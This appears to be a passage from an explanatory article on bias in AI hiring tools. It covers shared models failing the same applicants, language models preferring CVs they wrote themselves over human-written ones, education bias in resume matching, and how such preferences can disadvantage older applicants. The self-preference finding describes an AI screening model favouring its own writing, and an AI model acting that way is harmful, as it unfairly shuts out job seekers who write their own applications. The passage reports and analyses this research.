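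Before companies shared software, an applicant rejected by one prejudiced employer had a better chance with the next. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which 21 percent of firms accounted for 46 percent of the racial bias in callbacks. Software from a single supplier could spread the same preference to all its customers. In the researchers' experiments on three datasets, models trained on shared data failed the same people more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for racial groups. Sharing a large general-purpose model gave mixed results. The experiments counted model errors rather than rejections by employers, so they don't show how many job seekers are shut out in practice.

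People rejected by every employer have not necessarily been wronged. Bommasani and colleagues mention people who want to practise law but haven't passed the bar exam. A rule that always helps whoever does worst could also give up large benefits for many people to secure a tiny one for a few. The method is best used to find people whose treatment needs an explanation. It requires data from many employers about the same applicants, which no single employer has and privacy rules may make hard to collect.

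### Applicants who write their own CVs

Researchers identified people who don't use AI to write their applications as one disadvantaged group through experiments. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tested whether language models prefer CVs they have written. The researchers compared 2,245 CVs that people wrote before generative AI became common with equivalent versions written by models. They found evidence that models favour their own writing over both human writing and other models' writing.

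Who loses therefore depends on which model the employer uses. An applicant whose chatbot comes from the same company as the employer's screening software may gain, while someone who used a rival chatbot, or none, may lose. One employer could favour the same application that another disfavours.

This preference can also distort audits, because researchers often use language models to write test CVs. Yashwant and colleagues recommend having one model write the CVs and a model from a different family score them. The problem is smaller when the same text appears under two names, as in the Japanese study, because any preference for the writing affects both versions.

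People who write their own CVs are another group that discrimination law doesn't protect as such. Educational background is a similar case. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found that recent models had become less biased by gender and race but were still significantly biased by educational background. Education may be relevant to a job, so that bias needs closer examination before anyone calls it unfair. Whether an applicant wrote their own CV is much harder to defend as a measure of ability, except perhaps for a job that involves using AI.

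A preference for machine-written text can still harm a protected group if its members use AI less than other people do. Suppose 80 percent of applicants under 40 and 30 percent of older ones use a chatbot to write their CVs, and an employer's software shortlists 20 percent of machine-written CVs and 10 percent of the others. It will shortlist 18 percent of the younger applicants and 13 percent of the older ones, so the older applicants' rate is 0.72 times the younger applicants' rate. Yet a test that changed only the age on each CV would find no difference.
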